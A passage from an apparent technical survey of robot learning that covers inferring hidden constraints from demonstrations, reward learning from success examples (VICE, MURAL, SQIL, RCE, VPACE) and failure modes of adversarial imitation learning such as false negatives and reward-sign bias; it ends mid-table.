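In one test, the robot arm could move at up to 58 cm per second in each direction, but the demonstrators kept to secret limits of 19 cm per second vertically and 48 cm per second along one horizontal axis. After 30 demonstrations, the new method's policy broke these limits in 3.5% of its steps, compared with 28.1% for the older method. In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The method found 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was forbidden. The resulting policy entered forbidden space in under 1% of its steps, but it also avoided a lot of space it could have used.

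Much of this depends on the distance in step 3. The high-reward rollouts indicate where forbidden states may be, but the boundary comes from the one-class assumption that states far from the examples are bad. Peng and Billard set the distance for a simulated running robot by guessing that about 80% of the states an unrestricted policy visited were forbidden.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid running a possibly unsafe policy. They use the demonstrations to train a model that predicts how the robot moves. They then take short stretches of a demonstration, alter the expert's actions at random and use the model to predict the outcome. If the predicted outcome has a higher total reward than the original stretch, they train a network to treat the altered stretch as forbidden. They prove that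 this is correct when the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert who could have earned more without violating a constraint would have done so.

Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the altered stretches against the true bans in five simulated robot tasks. In every task, at least 92% of the selected stretches broke a ban, though some did so only after a delay. For a hopping robot with a limit on its foot angle, 8% of the selected stretches were violating the limit after one step and 72% at the end.

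A second training signal comes from the demonstrations themselves. If the expert passed up a small change in path that would have earned more reward, the edge of a forbidden region is probably nearby. The table shows how each signal performs alone, averaged over the five tasks. AUROC measures how well the network ranks permitted states above forbidden ones. The last column shows the gap between the share of recorded moves the network permits and the correct share.

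| Training signal | AUROC | Error in share permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Altered stretches only | 77.8% | 53 points |
| Expert's own path only | 56.4% | 23 points |
| Both | 74.9% | 12 points |

The network trained on only the altered stretches ranked states well but classified every recorded move as forbidden, and the resulting robots achieved almost nothing. Training on only the expert's path made the network too permissive in four of the five tasks.

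The full method also outperformed ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from recordings that could contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 for the full method and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. Every method had to mark 15% of the map as forbidden, so the comparison tests only how well each one located the forbidden areas. On the robot tasks, the full method reduced violations by 35% to 97%. For a four-legged robot with a limit on its joint speeds, the number of steps with violations fell from 82 to 15 per thousand. Zhang and colleagues trained these final policies on a mixed set of recordings, after removing the moves that the network classified as forbidden.

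### Mistakes, habits and the wrong reward

The strength of the evidence depends on how competent we think the demonstrators are. Suppose the only two routes are the one over the vase and the detour, and the route over the vase earns 2 more units of reward. If there is no ban, the model predicts that 88% of people will go over the vase, so seeing five people take the detour multiplies the odds of a ban by about 42,000. If people respond only half as strongly to reward, the factor is about 710. If they never noticed the shorter route, their detour is no evidence of a ban.

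Demonstrators also break rules. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single demonstration that briefly enters the forbidden area gives the ban a probability of zero, however many others avoid it. Peng and Billard allow for clumsy demonstrators by ignoring rollouts that earn only slightly more reward than the demonstration, with a margin of 3% in the cylinder test. As a result, their method can't detect a ban that reduces the demonstrator's reward by less than the margin.

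Zhang and colleagues give an example of how an imperfect demonstration can shift the result. In two tasks, they specified that the ban was a wall across the robot's path, so the learner had to infer only the wall's position, which was −3. From one demonstration by a running robot, the learner estimated −2.98. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstration was further from optimal, it estimated −2.05.

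Habits are harder to deal with than random mistakes. If an arm can reach the handle equally well from either side, and a right-handed person records ten approaches from the right, the formula favours a ban on approaching from the left by 1,024 to 1. But the ten recordings may reflect only one choice, as with the lamp in the photographs, and further recordings make the false ban look more certain. Recordings by people with different habits would help, unless they all learned the task from the same teacher.

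All these methods for finding bans also need to know what the demonstrator was otherwise trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and bans can account for the same demonstrations. People might go around the vase because passing over it is forbidden, or because the detour gives them a better view of the drawer. Researchers therefore usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of bans that explains the behavior the reward doesn't. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that the learner can observe the reward. Their method, however, weighs reward against an estimate of safety instead of setting a fixed boundary.

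Even a small error in the reward can matter. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose in all five tasks, including from 15 to 89 steps per thousand for the four-legged robot with the joint-speed limit. A network can predict the reward accurately and still be wrong about which small changes would increase it, and the method relies on those changes. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well reduced the robot's violations to 67 steps per thousand, but this requires knowing the true reward.

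Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the volunteers suggests a way to separate the two explanations. The researchers had learned the reward on an empty floor, so they could attribute the later change in the volunteers' routes to the obstacle. The robot's makers could likewise record some demonstrations with the vase in place and others without it.

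## How does reinforcement learning from examples of success work?

A robot that has only photographs of the open middle drawer, and no demonstrations, must find its own way there by trial and error. The plainest method has three steps:

1. Let the robot move at random and save the states it reaches.
2. Train a success classifier, with the photographs as successes and an equal number of the random states as failures.
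3. Keep the classifier fixed and train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output (or its logarithm) as the reward.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

An ideal classifier trained in this way outputs

p(s | e = 1) / (p(s | e = 1) + q(s)),

where e = 1 again means that the task is done, and q(s) is how often random movement produces the state s. An arm that moves at random hardly ever opens a drawer. The rule "a drawer is open" therefore separates the two sets of pictures just as well as "the middle drawer is open", and the training data give no reason to prefer the second rule. Stranger states, such as the gripper pressed against the camera, may appear in neither set. Both terms of the formula are then close to zero, and the ratio could be anything. The network still outputs a number for such a state, and if the number is high, reinforcement learning will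 tend to find it.

According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, the only sure way to prevent this with a fixed classifier is to supply negative examples that cover the whole state space, which nobody can do for camera images.

Fu, Singh and colleagues tested the plain method in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) on a simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a spot 3 m away. With the classifier's reward, the robot finished 2.71 m from the spot on average. With a second way of adding up the rewards, it finished 3.93 m away, further than where it started. It is unclear from the distances alone whether the robot had found a false positive or had no useful reward to follow.

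### Rewards as probabilities of an event

Fu and colleagues propose a method called VICE, which treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a),

where e is an event such as "the middle drawer is open" and a is the robot's action. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a policy that maximises the sum of these rewards is trying to make the event happen at every step. This is the ALL query. It suits tasks such as balancing, where the robot must never stop succeeding.

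For a drawer, it is enough if the event happens once. The ANY query therefore maximises the probability that the event happens at least once in the episode. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) · E[exp V(s′)] ),

where p is the probability that the event happens now, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the log-probability that it happens from then on. Either the event happens now, or it doesn't and the robot still has a chance later.

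Suppose an episode lasts three steps. One policy leaves the drawer ajar throughout, with a 30% probability of success at each step. Another spends two steps working on the handle, at 1% each, and then opens the drawer fully, at 90%. Under the ALL query, the first policy scores 0.3³ = 2.7% and the second 0.009%. Under the ANY query, the first scores about 66% and the second about 90%, so the second ranks higher, as the user wants. In a test with probabilities set by hand, a simulated arm had to throw a block at a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under both queries, but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL.

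The ANY formula treats each step as an independent chance of success, which is a problem when the probabilities come from a classifier. A robot that stays for 100 steps in a state rated at 5% gets a total success probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But if the 5% reflects uncertainty about one picture, classifying the same picture 100 times doesn't make success more likely.

VICE learns the event's probability by repeating a loop:

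1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the user's success examples from these new recordings.
3. Update the policy with the resulting reward, and go back to step 1.

When the policy starts opening the upper drawer, which is the wrong one, pictures of that drawer open enter the training data as negatives. The discriminator can then no longer identify success just by checking whether a drawer is open, so the reward for opening the upper drawer falls and the policy has to try something else.

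The discriminator has a special form,

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. The policy's own probabilities are known, so training adjusts only p. If the policy eventually reproduces the examples, D equals ½ everywhere, but p need not be flat, and in theory it still contains the event's probability. In practice the loop also files the robot's genuine successes as negatives, an error that positive-unlabelled methods try to correct.

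The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials, using the ALL query. In the last column, the robot received the true reward, which was 1 in a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Plain classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot ("Ant") | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object ("Pusher"), from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

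VICE beat the true reward on two of the tasks. This is possible because the true reward is zero nearly everywhere, so it gives no direction to a robot that hasn't yet reached the goal, while a learned probability can rise gradually as the robot gets closer. But VICE needed 500 success states for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pushing task, which is far more than a few dozen photographs.

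### Asking a person about the best-looking states

A user who can't supply thousands of photographs may still be willing to answer a few questions during training. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, by Singh, Yang and colleagues, the robot shows a person one of its recent camera images at regular intervals, and the person says whether the task is done.

Singh and colleagues ask about the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. The usual advice in machine learning is to ask about the examples the classifier is least sure of, those near 50%, but they found that this worked poorly. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so a false positive does harm only if its score is high. An error at 50% matters much less while the policy can reach images with higher scores.

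The researchers added these questions to both the plain classifier and VICE. They also changed VICE to reuse old recordings, which cut training on a real robot to between one and four hours. Each task began with 80 images of success. The robot asked 25 questions while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box, and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

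| Task | Plain classifier | Plain classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so some of the differences between methods may be luck. In simulation, where the researchers trained each method five times, results varied a good deal from run to run for both VICE without questions and the plain classifier with questions. But VICE with questions again did best on the two harder simulated tasks, and the plain classifier failed in most runs.

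A "no" answer gives the plain classifier a labelled failure, but it changes nothing in VICE because the image is already among the negatives. Only a "yes" affects VICE, by adding the image to the success examples. The improvement over VICE alone therefore came entirely from extra positive examples, chosen from the robot's own attempts. These examples also show the scene as the robot leaves it, which the user's original pictures may not.

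In the book task, the robot could put the book in any of several gaps on the shelf. The success images showed books in different gaps, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest gap. A single goal image would have required the robot to use the same gap every time.

### Rewarding states the robot hasn't tried

A classifier can also fail to guide the robot. Before the robot has moved a drawer, a well-trained classifier can easily tell the states it has reached from the success photographs, which show the drawer open, and may give all of those states a reward near zero. Singh and colleagues smooth the reward by blending pairs of images and their labels in training, so that a mixture of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. But a smooth reward can still lead the robot in the wrong direction. In a maze, states separated from the goal by only a wall may look close to success, although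 the route to the goal leads away from them.

*MURAL* handles this by making the classifier uncertain about states it knows little about. Its method, conditional normalised maximum likelihood, scores a state s as follows:

1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and note the probability p₁ that it now gives to success at s.
2. Do the same with the label "failure", and note the probability p₀ that the classifier gives to failure.
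3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s is similar to many recorded failures, the retrained classifier can't easily fit the label "success", so p₁ is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, and the reward is close to ½.

The simplest case is a classifier that treats every state separately. Suppose s occurs g times among the success examples and n times in the robot's own experience. After one added success, the best-fitting probability of success is (g + 1)/(n + g + 1). After one added failure, the best-fitting probability of failure is (n + 1)/(n + g + 1). The reward is therefore

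(g + 1) / (n + g + 2).

The reward for a state that appears in neither set is ½. It falls to 1/10 after eight visits and to 1/100 after 98. The robot therefore tries new states and stops returning to those that don't lead to success. Real classifiers generalise between states, so an untried state that resembles the success examples gets a higher reward than one that doesn't.

MURAL trains one network so that a single small update approximates each retraining, because retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long. In seven simulated tasks, including mazes, a robot arm and a robot hand, it generally learned faster than VICE and often reached a better final result. It also beat methods that reward novelty alone. In one maze, VICE got stuck at a point that was close to the goal in a straight line, while MURAL found the way round after covering about 70% of the maze. In another,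 the success examples left out some of the rewarded places. VICE went only to places like those in the examples, but MURAL found the others too.

The same formula would be a poor choice where mistakes are harmful. It gives half the maximum reward to any state the robot has never reached, including one where the vase lies broken on the floor. A conservative concept would give such a state no reward. In simulation, a broken vase does no harm, and the reward for that state falls close to zero after the robot has broken the vase a few dozen times.

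### Doing without a reward model

VICE and MURAL both train a reward model and then a policy. Most reinforcement learning methods also train a third function, which estimates each action's value, the total discounted reward the robot can expect after taking it. By the Bellman equation, an action's value is the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state. A simpler approach drops the reward model and learns values directly from the examples.

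*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses constant rewards. Every step in the user's examples gets a reward of 1, every step the robot takes gets 0, and each training batch contains equal numbers of both. The reward depends only on which set a step comes from, so there is no classifier to train.

A robot can learn even when all its own steps earn nothing, because an action's value includes the rewards that come later. Suppose the examples are photographs of the open drawer, and the learner treats each as a state that lasts forever and earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the value of such a state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. An action that leads straight to it then has a value of 99, and one taken 50 steps earlier has a value of about 60. The robot's own recordings show which action leads where.

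Reddy and colleagues designed SQIL to learn from whole demonstrations and tested it on a driving game. When the car began facing along the track, as in the demonstrations, SQIL scored 704, the same as the expert, and a policy that copied the expert's actions scored 698. They then started the car at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. The expert scored 480, SQIL 375 and the copying policy −45. The copying policy tended to drive straight into the grass, but SQIL turned the car back onto the road.

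In a similar test with a simulated lunar lander, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time from an unfamiliar start. The rate fell to 12% when training left out the lander's own experience, and to 47% when that experience came from random movement instead of the current policy. As with VICE, the experience used in training has to cover the states the policy reaches.

Constant rewards become a problem later in training. As the robot improves, more of its own steps look like the expert's but still earn 0, so the average reward for expert-like behaviour falls. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps this average from dropping below ½ at the usual settings. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training error levels off. They haven't proved that SQIL would reproduce the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations.

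### Recursive classification

Recursive classification of examples (RCE), a method from Eysenbach and colleagues, still uses a classifier but trains it to predict future success instead of present success. The classifier C(s, a) separates actions that will later lead to success from actions in general. With suitable weights on the two classes, the ratio C/(1 − C) equals the probability of success at a future step, where nearer steps count for more.

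The robot has no labelled examples of actions that lead to success, only of success itself. RCE gets round this with its own Bellman equation:

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) + γ · E[C′/(1 − C′)],

where C′ is the classifier's output at the next step. The chance of success later is a mixture of the chance of success now and the chance from the next state onwards.

In training, the user's examples get the label 1, with the small weight 1 − γ. For every other step, the algorithm computes the ratio w = C′/(1 − C′) at the next step and uses γw/(1 + γw) as the label. If γ = 0.99 and w = 0.5, the label is about 0.33, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.495, so each step away from success lowers the ratio by 1%. The policy picks actions with a high C.

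The algorithm never computes p(e = 1 | s), the probability that the current state is a success. It uses the fact that states likely to be successes appear more often among the user's examples. The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(s), is again a problem. Here it is how often the user was in state s while collecting the examples, successful or not, and nobody records that. RCE assumes that this frequency matches how often s occurs in the robot's data. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that VICE implicitly relies on the same assumption.

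They give the example of a person who usually puts things away on an eye-level shelf and a robot that mostly uses the shelf near the floor. Suppose the person uses the upper shelf 80% of the time, the robot uses it 20% of the time, and both shelves are equally acceptable. The upper shelf then appears in 80% of the success examples. Dividing each shelf's share of the examples by the robot's rate of using it gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the upper shelf and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the lower one. The upper shelf looks 16 times better, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach. Dividing by the person's rates would give 1 for both.

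One response is to plan for the worst. In the robust version of the problem, an adversary chooses the user's visiting rates to make the policy look as bad as possible, and the policy tries to do well anyway. For a policy that visits states at rates p^π(s), the adversary's best choice is proportional to

√( p^π(s) · p(s | e = 1) ).

Substituting this back, the policy's worst-case score is proportional to the square of Σ √( p^π(s) · p(s | e = 1) ). In the shelf example, a robot that always uses the lower shelf scores 0.2, one that always uses the upper shelf scores 0.8, and one that uses the upper shelf 80% of the time scores 1. Maximising this score is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance,

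H² = Σ ( √p^π(s) − √p(s | e = 1) )²,

which is zero when the robot's states have exactly the same distribution as the success examples.

A robust policy keeps working if some of the examples turn out to be wrong, because it doesn't depend on the easiest ones. But it also has to reproduce the user's habits. Even if a robot could quickly and correctly put everything on the lower shelf, it must use the upper one four times out of five, only because the user did.

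In a simple navigation task with two groups of success states, RCE went to the nearer group when it learned from a fixed set of data. When it kept collecting data with its current policy, it visited both groups, as a robust policy would. When the robot often visits one group, that group becomes more common in its data, which lowers the estimated probability of success there. Eysenbach and colleagues call their theoretical explanation for this "quite weak" because it assumes that the robot spends time only in success states.

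### How well RCE works

The main test used seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. RCE did better than every baseline, including VICE and SQIL, on all seven. No baseline made any progress on picking an object from a bin or on hammering a nail.

A single example worked about as well as 200 for opening a drawer, while pushing an object required 20 examples. The drawer task was easier than the one with the photographs because the robot received the drawer's position as a number instead of having to find it in an image, and because each example showed the gripper touching the handle. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried image versions of the seven tasks, RCE and all the baselines failed. RCE did learn three simpler tasks from images, including reaching for objects that differed in size from those in the examples.

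Adding labelled failures to RCE's training data left performance about the same on hammering and made it worse on opening a door. These failures were starting states, where the task is never done. They are the failures a classifier is least likely to get wrong, so the results give little evidence about how much near-misses would help.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's predictions are not well calibrated, even when the policy works. When its output corresponds to a 70% chance of success, the real rate may be very different. This doesn't matter when the robot only compares actions, but an operator couldn't use the prediction to decide whether to let the robot proceed.

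RCE's lead over SQIL hasn't held up. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) found that SQIL almost always did better than RCE on a set of tasks that included versions of those RCE was originally tested on. One possible reason is that Eysenbach and colleagues trained RCE with labels based partly on states ten steps ahead, but ran SQIL without this feature. It had considerably improved RCE's results on the drawer and pushing tasks.

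### When failures get higher values than success

SQIL can also go wrong, because it trains its value estimates on other estimates. In the earlier example, an open middle drawer is worth 100, and no other state should be worth more. But suppose the network has little data on a half-open upper drawer and happens to value it at 130. The action that leads there then gets a training target of 0.99 × 130 = 128.7, and the error spreads back to earlier steps. The policy then goes to the upper drawer, even though it never got a reward for doing so.

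Ablett and colleagues found that some policies for a simulated block-handling arm steered the arm toward states in which it had nearly inserted the wrong block or had grasped two blocks at once, because the network assigned these states higher values than real success.

Their method, VPACE, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · E[ max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)² ].

Q_max is the average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest value the rewards allow. If Q_max is 100 and the network's estimate for the upper drawer is 130, a penalty of 900λ pushes the estimate down. The penalty is zero for estimates between the two limits. Changing λ from 10 to 1 or 100 did not affect performance.

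The penalty stops a failure from having a higher value than a success, but the two can still be equal. If the network can't distinguish the upper drawer from the middle one, it may assign both a value of 100, and the robot will open whichever it can reach sooner.

VPACE also has the robot practice the simpler tasks of reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each has its own success examples and its own policy, and the robot switches between them during training. This practice makes the robot much more likely to come across the main task's goal. It also produces more varied data, which made the overestimated values worse on the block tasks. On those tasks, practice without the penalty improved performance at first, but performance later fell. On the other simulated tasks, the penalty made little difference.

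VPACE generally learned faster than the earlier methods across 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. With 50 success examples for each task and each practice skill, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither task. In simulation, cutting the examples from 200 to 100 had only a small effect on a difficult insertion task, but cutting them to ten hurt performance badly.

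Adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered VPACE's best performance. Ablett and colleagues suggest that the robot earned the same reward for states halfway through the task as for finishing it, so it had less incentive to finish. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that RCE failed when given states from whole demonstrations.

In two simulated tasks, the trained policies opened a door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and drove in a nail by throwing the hammer. Both outcomes matched the success examples, and nothing in the examples ruled out throwing. Ablett and colleagues therefore changed the controls so that the simulated hand could move only in small increments.

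### Adding recorded failures

Two methods from 2026 keep much of this approach but no longer learn from successes alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) starts with a reward for finishing the task and adds a bonus for staying close to past successful attempts and away from failed ones. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, at least in deterministic environments, and the robot learns that policy much faster. The method also brought large improvements in experiments on real robots, where actions don't always have the same effect.

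Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a reward model on a robot's own rollouts, each marked at the end as a success or a failure. They argue that reward models trained on expert demonstrations become unreliable on the failed attempts a policy makes while learning. Their model, eVTA₀, uses a task description and the most recent images to predict whether the rollout will succeed.

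As in RCE, most of the training labels come from the model's own prediction at the next step. This works because the probability of success now must equal the average probability one step later. For example, if the gripper is equally likely to hold the drawer handle or slip, and the chance of success is 80% after a hold and 20% after a slip, then the chance of success beforehand is 50%. Unlike RCE, eVTA₀ gets the true outcome at the end of every rollout, so it doesn't have to assume anything about where a user collected the examples.

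The reward is the predicted probability of success minus 1. Without the subtraction, a robot that hovered for 100 steps at a 60% chance of success would collect a total reward of 60, while one that finished in 20 steps would collect at most 20. With it, the robot that hovers gets −40 and the one that finishes gets at least −20.

These probabilities depend on the policy. Once the gripper is on the handle, a clumsy policy may have a 30% chance of success and a skilled one 80%. Wu and colleagues therefore update eVTA₀ with new rollouts during training, much as VICE refreshes its negatives. On the LIBERO tasks, a fixed eVTA₀ raised success rates by 5.4% to 13.8% over the starting policy. On real robots, the updated version raised them by 20% to 26%. Under conditions unlike those in the original training, the gain was 35% to 36%, 15% to 20% more than with a fixed eVTA₀. These gains require someone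 or something to judge how every rollout ended, and a user with only photographs of open drawers can't supply those judgements.

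## What goes wrong when the agent's own attempts are labelled as failures?

VICE trains its discriminator with the user's examples as positives and everything the robot does as negatives. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method of this kind, does the same with whole demonstrations. The negative labels are nearly all correct at first, but more of them are wrong as the policy improves.

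### How GAIL works

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, mainly because it often has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time it adjusts the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out to avoid this. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which records how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps given less weight. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces the policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. A learner can therefore try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

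An exact match would be a poor goal with only a few recordings, because the policy would have to avoid every state and action missing from them. GAIL uses a softer comparison, which a discriminator can estimate. It repeats the same loop as VICE, with a discriminator D(s, a) that gives the probability that a pair came from the expert. Training adjusts D to maximise

E_expert[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)],

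and the policy's reward is −log(1 − D).

(Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, so their formulas have D and 1 − D the other way round.)

On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while a policy that copied the expert's actions never got past 60%. However, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that although 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations are enough for most of these tasks, training can take 25 million steps of the agent's own experience.

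### How the labels become false

The ideal discriminator, as *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) writes it, is

D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_agent).

Suppose the discriminator judges whole attempts, a share s of the agent's attempts succeed, and the successful ones look just like the demonstrations. The discriminator then gives a success a score of 1/(1 + s), which is 0.99 when 1% of attempts succeed, 0.67 when half do and 0.5 when all do. Across these three cases, the reward for a success falls from 4.6 to 1.1 to 0.69.

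In theory, labelling the agent's attempts as failures does no harm, because a failure that never appears in the demonstrations still scores zero, so success always scores higher. But training doesn't stop at the ideal discriminator. When D is ½ everywhere, the two average losses add up to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A network can reduce this sum by finding any difference between the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. With a limited number of demonstrations there is always some difference, such as a lamp that was on in every demonstration.

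Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the false labels hurt performance. Their agent moved around a small grid world and followed instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the simulator's record of success to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negatives, and changed nothing else. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs, with the smallest demonstration sets (about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task).

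| Task | GAIL | GAIL with successes removed | GAIL with wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object at a given place | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With the small sets of demonstrations, ordinary GAIL did no better than copying the expert's actions. With 64 times as many demonstrations, it reached 95% to 99%, so the false labels mattered most when demonstrations were scarce.

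Removing the successes identifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because it requires knowing which attempts succeeded. The last column shows a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It pairs each of the agent's attempts with an instruction it wasn't following. An attempt to reach the yellow key will rarely succeed at "go to the red ball", so nearly all the negative labels are correct again. Żołna and colleagues added a second discriminator, trained to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, because the agent might otherwise exploit errors in the first. The method needs several different tasks, but a laboratory with only one can add others for training.

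### When the discriminator uses the wrong features

A discriminator can also pick up irrelevant features before the agent has any success. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019), a simulated arm was trained from images to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. GAIL learned the task, but it failed when the researchers put two more blocks on the table. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could perfectly distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's attempts. The arm couldn't control where the blocks started, so nothing it did could earn the reward.

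Two checks support this explanation. During training, the discriminator's scores for the 100 demonstrations rose towards 1, but it scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. When the researchers started the agent's attempts with the blocks in positions from the demonstrations, the agent learned much better.

The usual defence against memorising is to alter the training images at random by cropping them, changing their brightness and adding noise. With the extra blocks, this raised the agent's score from about 5 to about 30 out of a possible 200. These alterations can't solve the problem, because the discriminator has to locate the red block to judge whether the arm has lifted it, and a network that can do that can also locate the other two blocks.

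The researchers' method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to ignore irrelevant differences. It uses the first ten frames of every demonstration and attempt. The arm has done nothing yet in these frames, so any difference between the two groups must be irrelevant. If the discriminator separates the frames at least as well as chance, TRAIL reverses its loss on them, so that the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks. It also worked when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour from the agent's.

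TRAIL can remove only differences that are visible in the chosen frames. If human demonstrators move more smoothly than the agent, the first ten frames won't reveal the difference. Żołna and colleagues also ended an attempt once its score had stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row, so that successful behaviour rarely entered the negatives. This helped on simpler tasks but was not enough for inserting a block. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead adds a training penalty that favours features whose connection with the expert holds beyond the training set.

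### The sign of the reward

GAIL has another fault, which comes not from false labels but from the formula that turns D into a reward. Because D lies between 0 and 1, −log(1 − D) is never negative, and log D, a common alternative, is never positive. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so the first formula gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode and the second an incentive to end it quickly, whatever the demonstrations show.

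If an untrained discriminator outputs ½ for everything, the reward −log(1 − D) gives the agent 0.69 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that finishes after 20 steps collects 12.6 in total, and one that never finishes collects 69.3. With the reward log D, each step earns −0.69 instead, so the best policy is to end the episode at once, for instance by falling over.

Kostrikov and colleagues ran this experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards it for staying upright. With the discriminator fixed at ½ and no demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy that copied the expert's actions. A good result on such a task may therefore have little to do with what the discriminator has learned.

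Training the discriminator doesn't remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, which could be the gripper beside the drawer handle, the gripper on the handle, and the drawer open, where the episode ends. The expert grasps the handle and pulls. The agent grasps, lets go, grasps again and then pulls. Grasping makes up half the steps in both cases, so the ideal D for it is ½ and its reward is 0.69. Pulling is half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. Letting go never appears in the demonstration and earns nothing. At γ = 0.99,

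- the expert's path earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78;
- the agent's path earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

Going round again pays even more. Grasping still makes up half of the agent's steps, so each further grasp earns nearly another 0.69.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's attempts from the positive examples, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes early.

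Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and has its own learned reward. If D is ½ there too, the reward −log(1 − D) gives the agent 0.69 per step whether or not it finishes, so it no longer gains by stalling. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. With this reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely without the fix and learned quickly with it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead changes the reward formula, for tasks where an episode can end in several ways.

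### Learning from a fixed archive

If the robot can't practise, the unlabelled recordings never change, and the discriminator has as long as it needs to memorise them. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* describes a method called ORIL for this case. Its simplest version trains a reward R(s) to minimise

E_demonstrations[−log R(s)] + E_archive[−log(1 − R(s))].

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when R is 1 on every demonstration and 0 on every other recording in the archive, including the successes. ORIL then uses R to label the same recordings and trains a policy on them, so a reward model that had memorised its training labels would label those successes as failures again. To prevent this, ORIL trains the reward model on half of the archive and the policy on all of it.

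The researchers also deliberately tested a fully memorised reward, giving 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every other step. They compared it with reward models that had only general protection (altered images and the divided archive), a PU version of the loss, and TRAIL. The table shows average scores on two tasks for a simulated arm, each with 8,000 recordings.

| Reward | Slide | Stack a banana |
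|---|---|---|
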